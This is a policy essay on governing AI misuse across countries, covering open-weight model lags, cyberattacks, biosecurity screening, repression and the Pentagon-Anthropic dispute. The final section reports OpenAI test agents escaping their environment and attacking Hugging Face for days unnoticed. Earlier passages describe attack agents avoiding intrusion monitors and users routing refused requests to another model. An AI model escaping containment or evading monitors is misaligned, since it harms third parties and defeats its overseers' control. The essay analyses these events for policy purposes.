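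For misuse, the lag ends when the first developer outside the regime publishes the weights of a capable model. Criminals then need only enough computing power to run the model, not the budget to train one. Even if ten Chinese developers withheld their weights, criminals would have access once an eleventh released an equally capable model. The lag could also grow without a treaty if Chinese companies kept their best models private.

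### How far behind open-weight models are

The research group Epoch AI measures the lag between AI models with an index that combines many benchmarks into a single scale. It takes the score of a leading Chinese model and calculates how much earlier an American model reached the same level. In January 2026 it found that Chinese models had trailed American models by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. A few months earlier, Epoch had used the same index to find that the best open-weight models from any country lagged the best models overall by about three months on average.

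CAISI's 2025 evaluation measured the gap in scores at one point in time rather than the lag in time. It ran DeepSeek's and American companies' models on 19 benchmarks and found the widest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. An index of general ability may therefore understate the lag in hacking. It may also understate the lag if developers tune their models to well-known benchmarks, or if American companies keep stronger models for internal use.

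These measurements predate the models used in the autumn attacks, and later assessments suggest that the gap in hacking ability has narrowed. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that by July 2026 open-weight models were approaching the leading American companies' models in cyber ability. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, said that open models could soon match Claude Mythos, according to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*. Neither assessment includes an estimate of the gap in months.

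The length of a lag also depends on the date it is measured from. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI reported that its o1 model scored 74% on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American school students. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1, with a reported score of 79.8%. If the threshold is 74% on that exam, the lag was 130 days. But OpenAI released only a weaker preview in September, and the full o1 came out on 5 December, 46 days before R1. Anyone who waited for the full release before starting to prepare lost almost two thirds of the 130 days.

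### Spending the time on adaptation

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that governments should plan around this interval between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. She calls it an adaptation buffer. Because a given capability keeps getting cheaper, preventing its spread for good would require ever more intrusive control over who may own computers and what they may run. Toner would rather use the buffer to make society less vulnerable. In cybersecurity, that means finding and patching flaws, starting with the most important systems.

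A partial regime suits this strategy because members can patch their own systems without China's agreement. The benefit of a longer lag depends on how fast they patch. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that defenders fix half of the remaining vulnerable systems every four months. If distillation or theft cut the lag from eight months to four, the share of systems still vulnerable at the end of it would double, from a quarter to half. If defenders fixed nothing, a lag would only delay the damage.

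If good practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks, as the NCSC found, then defence works without expensive new inventions, even when attackers have capable open models and no company can cut them off. That supports Toner. But organisations had had years to fix many of these weaknesses, far longer than any plausible AI lag, and had not done so, which should worry her. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. More time alone would probably have changed little. Members would also have to make organisations act, for example through legal duties to patch, liability for neglect, or money for hospitals and local governments that cannot afford the work.

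Some evidence suggests that ordinary defences help. Trent (2026) reports in *ARTEX at Scale* that Vapor Panda's agents deliberately avoided computers with software that watches for intrusions. This protects those computers, but some of the attacks may move to organisations with weaker security. The NCSC also found the frameworks noisy and easy to detect, though it warned that future versions might be stealthier. Vehent is less optimistic, because each request in the Korean attacks looked normal and only the combination of many weak signals, such as customer numbers that changed systematically, revealed the intruder. The noise therefore helps only organisations that collect and compare such signals.

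Good security practice is also becoming more demanding. On 1 December 2026 the NCSC announced that two AI models had solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, a simulated network with no planted flaws. It advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to patch within hours, as KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports. If open-weight models reach that level after Epoch's average lag of seven months, attackers will have them by about July 2027. Epoch's shortest and longest lags would put the date at April 2027 and February 2028. Few organisations could go from patching in weeks to patching in hours by April 2027, and a prudent government would plan for that date.

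### Harms that leave no time to adapt

Adaptation fails if the buffer is too short to put the defence in place. Operators of power stations and factories often cannot stop their equipment to install a patch, and some old devices will never receive one. There may also be no buffer, because an outsider could cross a threshold first or steal a member's weights the day a model is finished. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

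Some damage is also permanent. Japan's regulator counted leaks affecting about 260 million people between April and mid-October, with many people counted more than once, and patching software will not make their information private again. A society can absorb many leaks and learn from each, but it cannot rely on trial and error with engineered pandemics, because a single one may kill millions before anyone has a vaccine.

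This objection limits Toner's strategy but does not refute it. Delay is still useful when adaptation is incomplete, because it postpones the harm and leaves time for other measures. But when a single release could do irreversible damage that no defence would stop, members need developers outside the regime to withhold the weights. An agreement with China limited to tests for the few capabilities this dangerous would require much less of Beijing than a general regime, and might be easier to reach.

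### The case for open weights

Defenders use open-weight models too. A bank can search its own code for flaws without sending that code to a foreign company, and a security tester can work without filters that flag legitimate tests as attacks. Nobody can withdraw the model, which matters to foreign defenders who lost access to Claude Mythos overnight in June 2026. Independent researchers can also study an open model's inner workings and look for weaknesses its developer missed.

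How far this offsets the danger depends on which models defenders and attackers could use otherwise. Large companies in programmes such as Project Glasswing already have stronger hosted models, so open weights help them little, but they help small firms and countries without such access more. Criminals gain a great deal, because hosted services try to exclude them. Without restricting any open model, a coalition could help defenders by giving many more of them, including those in poorer countries, early and cheap access to its best hosted models.

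## Biological weapons made with AI help

A contagious biological weapon is the clearest case of misuse in one country that could harm every country. Whoever releases it cannot control how far it spreads, and the disease would spread to countries in the regime as easily as to those outside it. But such an attack takes more physical work than a cyberattack. The attacker has to obtain materials, make the weapon in a laboratory and release it, so governments have chances to intervene regardless of who built the AI model.

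### The stages of an attack

A biological attack has six broad stages. Somebody forms the intention, learns what to do, obtains materials and equipment, does the laboratory work and releases the pathogen, which then spreads. AI can give advice at most of these stages, but somebody still has to act on it.

| Stage | What members can do by themselves | What depends on outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- |
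| Intention | Investigate suspects at home and share leads | Investigation of suspects abroad |
| Knowledge | Put safeguards on their own models and withhold dangerous weights | Safeguards and releases of Chinese models |
| Materials | Make suppliers check orders and customers | Suppliers that sell without checks |
| Laboratory work | License and inspect laboratories | Laboratories elsewhere |
| Release | Police likely targets | Releases abroad |
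| Spread | Detect outbreaks, make vaccines, stock protective equipment, clean indoor air | Early warning from the country where an outbreak starts |

The attacker has to get through every stage for the attack to succeed. If a measure halves the chance of success at one stage and nothing else changes, it halves the chance that the whole attack succeeds. Members of the regime can therefore reduce the risk at the materials stage even if the knowledge came from a Chinese model they do not control. Within a single stage, however, the attacker has the advantage, because one careless supplier or one unguarded model may be enough to get through it.

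### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on how much AI helps beginners comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no experience of lab biology. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped lab on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used has no known link to disease. Seventy-six participants could search the internet but had no AI. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

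Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. People with AI did better on four of the five separate tasks. The largest gain was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, but that difference was not statistically significant. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (a hindrance) to 2.62 times.

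The models often recommended the wrong materials, and beginners could not easily tell. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video is better than text at showing how to handle equipment.

Few people in either group finished, which weakens this null result. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. The models are also more than a year old. The participants were beginners with four hours of training in using AI, so we can infer little from the result about what a trained biologist could do with the same help.

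Other features of the trial made the work easier than a real attack would be. Participants did not have to build a laboratory, obtain materials or hide what they were doing, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. The trial is good evidence that chatbots had not turned ordinary people into capable virologists by mid-2025, but it is poor evidence about the worst case today.

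### What newer models can do

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports the tests Anthropic ran before releasing the model in September. It defines two thresholds against which Anthropic judges its models. A model crosses the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the rare specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

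Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as past the lower threshold, as a precaution, but not the higher one. It reached the same conclusions about Mythos 5 in June, but said it was much less clear than for earlier models that Mythos 5 had not passed the higher threshold. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The tests behind the September decision suggest that the model helps trained people more than beginners. Biology experts who tried to plan attacks with it gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. Nobody has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4, the level of a world-leading expert. The model's early plans were too optimistic, some of its figures were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and it seldom produced new ideas. Users who knew the subject caught such errors, but others kept working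 from them.

In another exercise, five teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using AI. Two teams had specialists in plant disease, and three had general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. A group that lacks one particular specialist may therefore gain a great deal from AI, even if a group with no biologist gains little. This is worrying because the people best placed to misuse these models may have ordinary scientific careers and good reasons to ask about viruses.

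In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, quotes Anthropic's results for the version it released in November. Graders estimated that without the model, teams would have needed 15 working days to match their 16-hour projects, up from 8.4 days for projects done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no project has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model has not crossed the higher threshold. He complains that Anthropic has not said what result would count as crossing it, and he doubts that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

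In an outside review of the public evidence for the September decision, MCNAIR points out that Anthropic depends on tests that take a lot of human work. Anthropic changed its definition of the higher threshold during 2026, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). The company currently sets the threshold and decides whether its own product has crossed it. The mandatory outside testing that Amodei proposes would end this arrangement for every developer in the coalition.

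### Requests that Anthropic blocked

Anthropic has caught several scientists using Claude for research that could contribute to a weapon. According to FOX Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, the company's September report on misuse includes five such cases. All of them involved models weaker than Fable and Mythos. In one, a scientist wanted help with a grant application for experiments that would make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic did not name the institute or its country.

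Anthropic could not tell whether the scientists meant harm, since similar experiments can lead to vaccines. It banned them anyway, because they had evaded its regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their work, and because a mistake could do so much harm. But the scientists in the grant case used a platform that automatically passed their refused requests to another AI model, so the ban may have had little effect on them.

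Strict filters also obstruct medicine. In August, Anthropic reduced the number of biology requests blocked by Fable 5 by about 85%, but still barred fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Biomedical organisations can apply for the less restricted Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI offers its specialised biology model only to qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners (OpenAI, *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card*, 2026).

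Vetting of this kind works better for biology than for hacking, because most legitimate virologists work for institutions that a company can identify. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed Anthropic's report, told Volz that only trusted researchers should have access to models this capable. A partial regime could require this of all developers in member countries and keep one shared list of approved institutions, so that a laboratory in Kenya or Brazil would not have to apply to each company separately.

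### Safeguards on Chinese models

Public evidence on the biological safeguards of Chinese models is thinner and older. In February 2025 Amodei said that DeepSeek's model was worse at withholding dangerous biological information than any other model Anthropic had tested, though he did not consider it dangerous at the time. Amodei's company competes with DeepSeek, and he favours export controls against China. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, published its own tests of Chinese and American models. The lab could not rule out that most of the models had entered the middle of its three risk zones for biology and chemistry.

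Chinese institutions have at least adopted testing in principle. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece, notes that Shanghai AI Lab and the safety organisation Concordia AI have written a framework that requires tests for extreme risks before release. China's standards committee for cybersecurity has moved in the same direction. The framework binds only developers who adopt it, and testing offers no protection if a developer publishes the model regardless of the results.

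Users can remove an open-weight model's refusals. If Chinese models trail by seven months, the average Epoch found, one would match Mythos 5 around January 2027. Members would then have to rely on stopping attackers at later stages of the pathway to a biological weapon.

### Screening DNA orders

Many laboratories buy custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers. A supplier can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check that the customer is a genuine researcher. Both checks work whether the customer's plan came from an American model, a Chinese model or a textbook.

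Most of this screening began as a voluntary effort. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, commits its members to checking orders and customers. It has long estimated that they have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. The members have included BGI and GenScript, which have large operations in China, so the voluntary system already reaches further than a coalition of democracies would.

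Governments have been slow to make screening compulsory. The United States issued voluntary guidance in 2010. In 2024 it drew up a framework requiring federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, but President Trump ordered a revision in May 2025. American screening rules do not cover the whole private market, according to Harvard's Belfer Center. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025. The leading members of any coalition could therefore do much more at home before blaming China for gaps in screening.

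Screening that covers 80% of the market stops fewer than 80% of attackers, because attackers choose where to order. An attacker who knows of a supplier that does not screen will go there, while others have to try suppliers at random and risk exposure with each refusal. To use invented numbers, if half of all refusals led to an arrest, the police would catch these attackers before anyone shipped the order in two cases out of three with 80% of suppliers screening, and in about nine out of ten with 95%. But if suppliers refused orders without telling anyone, the attacker would eventually find one that shipped. A duty to report suspicious orders therefore matters as much as wide coverage, and a single outside supplier that advertised its lack of checks could undo much of the benefit of both.

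Members could put some pressure on such a supplier by forbidding their own universities and companies to buy from anyone who does not screen. A foreign supplier would then have to choose between those customers and the few who want no checks. Members could also inspect shipments at customs, since DNA, unlike a model's weights, has to be shipped physically. But inspections would probably achieve less than a purchasing rule, because the parcels are tiny and look ordinary.

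AI could make screening less reliable. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that screening against fixed lists will probably miss AI-designed agents, because new designs may not resemble anything listed. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 could get past some screening criteria but did not reliably produce designs that met all the test's requirements. Anthropic doubts that the test is a good guide to real danger.

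Defenders can also improve the screening software. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins could slip past it. Before publishing, the team worked with its makers on a patch that raised detection of the most plausible designs to about 97%. Any supplier can install such a patch, whether or not its government belongs to a coalition.

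### Rules for equipment

Some laboratories own machines that make DNA, so they do not have to order it from outside suppliers. Members could require manufacturers to build screening into these machines and to check who buys them.

A partial regime for biological equipment already exists. The Australia Group, formed in 1985, coordinates the export controls of 42 countries and the European Union, and its list includes some DNA synthesisers. China does not belong to it but adopted similar controls in 2002. A country outside a coalition may therefore copy its rules, especially if they impose little burden and help the country's companies to trade. Adopting controls does not guarantee that a country will enforce them well. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) recommends stronger standards for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens and stricter DNA screening, but it does not expect any single reform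 to be enough.

### Stopping an outbreak on arrival

Members can look for unfamiliar pathogens in hospital samples, in sewage and in wastewater from arriving aircraft, which gives them some warning even if the government where the outbreak began stays silent. If infections double every five days, detecting the outbreak 15 days sooner means the response starts with an eighth as many people infected.

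Vaccines take longer. In 2020, 326 days passed between the publication of the coronavirus's genetic sequence and Britain's approval of the first fully tested vaccine. Governments and vaccine developers have since set a goal of 100 days. In that time, an unchecked outbreak that doubled every five days would grow from 100 infections to about 100 million. These figures make it easy to understand why Amodei believes attackers have a strong advantage in biology. An attacker can prepare for years and needs to succeed only once, while defenders must identify something new and protect billions of people within weeks. Amodei suggests that faster approval of medicines may help, but it would not shorten the time needed to develop and make a vaccine.

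Some defences work before anyone has identified the pathogen. Reusable respirators protect nurses and delivery drivers against almost any airborne pathogen, and filters or ultraviolet light can clean the air in schools and offices. These measures do not have to be perfect, because an outbreak shrinks once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If that number started at 3, protective equipment cut transmission by 40%, and cleaner air cut what was left by 45%, the number would fall to 0.99, whereas either measure alone would leave it above 1.

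These defences would also save lives in natural pandemics and after laboratory accidents, so the case for them does not depend on how dangerous AI models prove to be. But they are expensive and take years to install. A coalition could not protect itself completely while the disease spread elsewhere, because travellers would keep bringing it back and it might evolve to escape the vaccines. Members would therefore have a selfish reason to share vaccines and equipment with outsiders, including China.

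### The failure of 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned these weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a large weapons programme. In 1995 negotiators began work on a protocol that would have made countries declare relevant sites and accept visits to them. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and that visits would expose the country's biodefence work and its companies' trade secrets. That December the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the treaty's review conference adjourned without an agreement.

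The natural leader of a coalition of democracies, not China, therefore ended the talks. Ryan's hope for global verification faces the same difficulty whoever belongs to the regime, because a weapons laboratory can look just like a vaccine laboratory. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, the American defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon points out that biological laboratories and computers lack the large, distinctive sites that make other arms easier to monitor.

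### A shared interest in stopping terrorists

O'Hanlon's essay is one of four by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. All four essays call for the two governments to cooperate against AI misuse by terrorists and criminals. Kyle Chan, an American participant, argues that the two countries have a common interest in preventing such attacks despite their rivalry, and neither government would gain from letting a terrorist start a pandemic.

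Chan proposes common guidelines for what models may output on biological, chemical and cyber topics. These would prevent what he calls "safety arbitrage", in which attackers seek out the country whose models have the weakest restrictions. He also wants the American and Chinese governments to share information about people who try to misuse models, and to set up a crisis hotline. Qi Haotian, a Chinese participant, favours starting with small steps that each country can take in parallel, such as safeguards on chemical and biological answers. Zheng Lefeng, another Chinese participant, thinks two countries are not enough, because attackers would turn to the least regulated system anywhere. Zheng would start with an agreement between Washington and Beijing and build it into a wider one under the United Nations.

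The US and China have so far made only modest progress in cooperating on AI. Their first official talks on the subject, in Geneva in May 2024, produced nothing substantive, as Zheng acknowledges. In May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, according to GCSP.

Suspicion about state weapons programmes makes cooperation harder. Weber told Volz that Russia, China and North Korea are still developing prohibited biological weapons, and he wants to deny their researchers access to American models. China says it complies with the convention. If Weber is right, a shared interest in stopping terrorists would do nothing about the Chinese state's own weapons work. That work could also make Chan's exchange of information risky, because a government could use details of how a company spotted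 a suspicious scientist to hide its own scientists.

Each country could avoid most of this problem by screening DNA orders and testing new models at home, without showing the other its laboratories or detection methods. The hardest promise for Beijing would be to stop Chinese developers from publishing the weights of any model that failed a biological test, because open release has won those companies users around the world. That promise would also be the easiest to check. Unlike a weapons laboratory, which can stay hidden for decades, a published model can be downloaded and tested by anyone the same day.

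## Governments that use AI against their own people

Unlike a pandemic, repression mostly hurts people inside the country whose government carries it out. That does not necessarily make it an easier problem for a partial regime, because whether a harm spreads (its spillover) is separate from whether members can reduce it (their reach). If Chinese police use AI to track dissidents, little of the harm spreads to member states, and members can do little to stop it.

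| | Members can reach the people responsible | Members mostly cannot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm stays in one country | A member's police track protesters with AI | China's police do the same |
| Harm crosses borders | A terrorist plans an attack with a hosted American model | A terrorist plans it with a downloaded Chinese model |

Members can still defend themselves against the attack in the bottom right-hand corner, for instance by screening DNA orders. They have no similar way to protect the victims of repression abroad, who live under the government that harms them. Members can offer asylum and pay for tools that get round censorship, but this help reaches few of the people affected.

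### Why rulers need people

Even a dictator depends on other people to read intercepted letters, staff the ministries and, if protests spread, shoot protesters. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff, one for every 180 citizens, and many more informers. It still could not save the government after local commanders in Leipzig decided not to use force against some 70,000 marchers that October. In Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the attempted coup collapsed. Refusal does not always work. In May 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops into Beijing, but his superiors replaced him and the troops went anyway.

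AI could weaken both limits. The Stasi had to choose whom to watch, but a language model can read everyone's messages. Amodei warns that AI could also infer intimate details of every citizen's life from widely available information. He adds that an automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to refuse. He also fears propaganda tailored to each person over years, and AI advisers that plan strategy for a ruler (The Decoder, *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*). *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) extends the argument to democracies. A would-be dictator now needs the support of many soldiers and officials, but sufficiently advanced AI could do their jobs and be loyal to one person.

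No government has an army like that yet. Mass surveillance is much further along.

### Surveillance in Xinjiang

One of the best-documented cases comes from Xinjiang, the region of western China where most Uyghurs live. Human Rights Watch obtained a phone app that police there used, had a security company reverse-engineer it, and described the results in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The app fed a central database, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which also drew on checkpoints and cameras. The system flagged people for behaviour such as using too much electricity or avoiding the front door, and prompted officers to investigate them. A government bulletin that journalists obtained in 2019 reports that in one week of June 2017 the platform produced the names of 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang, and that officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training"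 and detained 706 as criminal suspects. Beijing describes the campaign as counter-terrorism and vocational training.

The software was simple by the standards of 2026 and needed many people. Officers typed in much of the data, visited homes and made the arrests. This reliance on people did little to protect the detainees, because enough officers followed orders. The need for human cooperation probably restrains a state less when it represses a minority than when it cracks down on the majority, from which most soldiers come. AI may therefore change less for groups like the Uyghurs, whom the state could already repress, than for populations that their own army would hesitate to attack.

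### What members can do from outside

Members can refuse to sell technology used for repression. In October 2019 the United States restricted exports to Hikvision, SenseTime and six other Chinese technology companies over their part in repression in Xinjiang. This keeps members' companies out of the abuse, but China has its own surveillance industry, and an autocrat refused by members can usually buy from it. Steven Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), written for the Carnegie Endowment, found Chinese firms supplying AI surveillance technology in 63 countries and American firms in 32. Withholding advanced chips may achieve more, since reading a billion people's messages with language models takes a lot of computing power, but a database like the one in Xinjiang can run on ordinary servers.

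Members can do a little more about this abuse when their companies host the model, because the companies can ban users. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned a user, probably linked to a Chinese government body, who wanted ChatGPT's help writing a proposal for a system that would warn of travel by Uyghurs. But an open-weight Chinese model could do that kind of writing nearly as well.

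Amodei proposes making membership conditional on renouncing AI-powered repression. This could sway a government that badly wants chips and has not yet decided how to use AI in policing, but probably not China, whose leaders treat control at home as necessary for their survival.

### Limits on members' own governments

A coalition has much more influence over its own members' conduct. This matters because, while members lead in AI, their governments will be the first able to buy the most capable surveillance systems and weapons.

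Amodei proposes several limits for the United States and wants other members to adopt similar ones. He would ban the use of fully autonomous weapons against Americans, ideally by police as well, but allow it against foreign enemies. A court or legal panel might be able to switch off the weapons that are still allowed, or developers might train them to respond to legitimate oversight. He would also stop agencies from bulk-buying the personal data that people have given to private companies, a practice current law allows. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action would have a right to AI at least as capable as what the government uses against them.

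Governments tend to exempt themselves from AI rules. The European Union's AI Act excludes military, defence and national security uses, and the Council of Europe's 2024 AI treaty lets states exempt activities that protect national security. A coalition that copied these exemptions would bind companies and ordinary police forces but not the agencies with the most powerful systems.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

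American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept, and Amodei publicly refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth forbade military contractors to do business with the company and declared it a supply chain risk, a label that Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems.

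The Pentagon's case is mainly that the government should decide how the military uses AI, because voters can remove a government that misuses its army but have no such power over a supplier. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell's assurance that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If so, the restrictions were unnecessary, and accepting them would have given a company a say in military operations. Emil Michael, the official who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for any exception. He also feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in wartime. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer,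 2026) argues that a critical supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic replied that it knew its product's weaknesses and was not trying to make military decisions. Amodei thought Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI can do with data about Americans, which helps explain why Parnell's assurance did not resolve the dispute. If agencies may lawfully buy personal data in bulk, they can keep a promise to obey the law and still do some of what Anthropic feared. The company could enforce its terms only through the contract, because it could not see the Pentagon's prompts or shut down a model already on military systems.

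The courts have split. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing beforehand. The government had by then backed away from its claim that Anthropic had secret access to deployed models. Lin added that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's parallel designation of Anthropic under a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to block authorised tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought a contractor's honest enforcement of its restrictions was not the kind of risk the law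 covers (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Lin's ruling was still in effect then, but the appeals decision lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own work.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

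Neither case depended on whether the government should use AI in the two disputed ways. In its petition, Anthropic argued that the appeals ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon can buy from companies that set no such terms, and Hegseth said there were many. A contract is therefore a weak limit on a government. An act of Congress would address part of each side's complaint, because elected officials would set the limit and the Pentagon could not escape it by changing suppliers.

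### Who would restrain the strongest member

Amodei's coalition would leave each nation with "full authority over its own affairs", so other members could criticise American conduct but not overrule it. They have some leverage, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips. But Taiwan and the Netherlands depend on the United States for their defence and would be very unlikely to cut off its supply of chips or machines over how it treats its own citizens. A threat to expel the United States would be no more credible. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in 2022 and carried on without it, but the coalition would lose most of its frontier developers.

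Restraint on the strongest member would have to come mainly from its own courts, legislature and AI companies. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI developers audit their systems for secret loyalties and share frontier systems with several parties, so that no small group has sole access. They also want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI and to buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. Using several suppliers makes it harder for one company's leaders to take control of an army through the AI they supply, a danger related to the one the Pentagon feared from Anthropic. But it also makes it easier for a government to drop any supplier that refuses an order.

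The members' rules could still help people who want to restrain their own government. If the coalition regularly inspected each member's conduct and published the results, an opposition party or a judge could cite them. In the terms of the earlier model, members' systems may account for much of this risk, but the fraction *e* that the regime removes could be small, because governments would be enforcing the rules against themselves.

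### Whether repression belongs in a safety regime

"AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me," Amodei wrote in January 2026, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports. The case for calling it a catastrophic risk depends on how long it could last as well as how many people it would harm. In a hypothetical example, an autocracy with a 4% chance of ending each year would last 25 years on average. If AI cut that chance to 0.5%, the average would be 200 years. In a country of 1.4 billion people, an autocracy lasting that long would be a catastrophe even if it harmed nobody abroad. But nobody knows whether AI would have such an effect. A ruler's allies might still turn on one another, and the economy might still fail.

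A coup in a leading AI country would also have large effects abroad. The new ruler would control some of the world's most capable weapons and could use them against other countries. Someone who relied on AI to seize power would also have fewer people to check what the AI was doing, so a system with aims of its own could take control more easily. The plotters could come from outside politics and the military. Amodei lists AI companies as a source of risk because they control both the models and the experts who know how to use them.

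However, conditions on how governments treat their citizens could turn a safety regime into an ideological bloc. China might accept a rule against helping terrorists make pathogens, since that would protect its own people along with everyone else's, but refuse a rule against repression, which would require some governments to give up a means of staying in power. Tying the two rules together could therefore leave the world with neither. The Decoder reports that Amodei wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A Chinese official who read that would have more reason to treat the coalition's safety inspectors as spies.

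Defenders of such conditions can point to the Helsinki Accords of 1975. The Soviet Union accepted their human rights clauses because the accords also recognised Europe's postwar borders, and dissidents in Moscow then used those clauses to demand that their government honour them. China would probably want something equally valuable in return, such as an end to chip controls, and Amodei would refuse that trade.

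Separate agreements would avoid much of the conflict. Any government could join the agreements on testing models, screening DNA and reporting incidents, however it treated its citizens, but access to advanced chips and mutual defence would also depend on its conduct. Democracies would then have to work on safety with governments whose repression they condemn, as they already do under the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons.

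## Loss of control in a member's laboratory: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the American company whose platform developers use to share models and data. The agents were copies of a model that work through a task by themselves with software tools. Nobody chose this attack, whereas in misuse and repression somebody chooses to do harm. The attack was not a catastrophe, and OpenAI could switch the agents off once it knew about them. But for days they did things the company did not want while it was unaware of the attack, so this was a partial loss of control. It happened in the United States, which any coalition of democracies would include.

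### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit software flaws. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, and it turned off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it offers to the public. OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent and to work with other agents.

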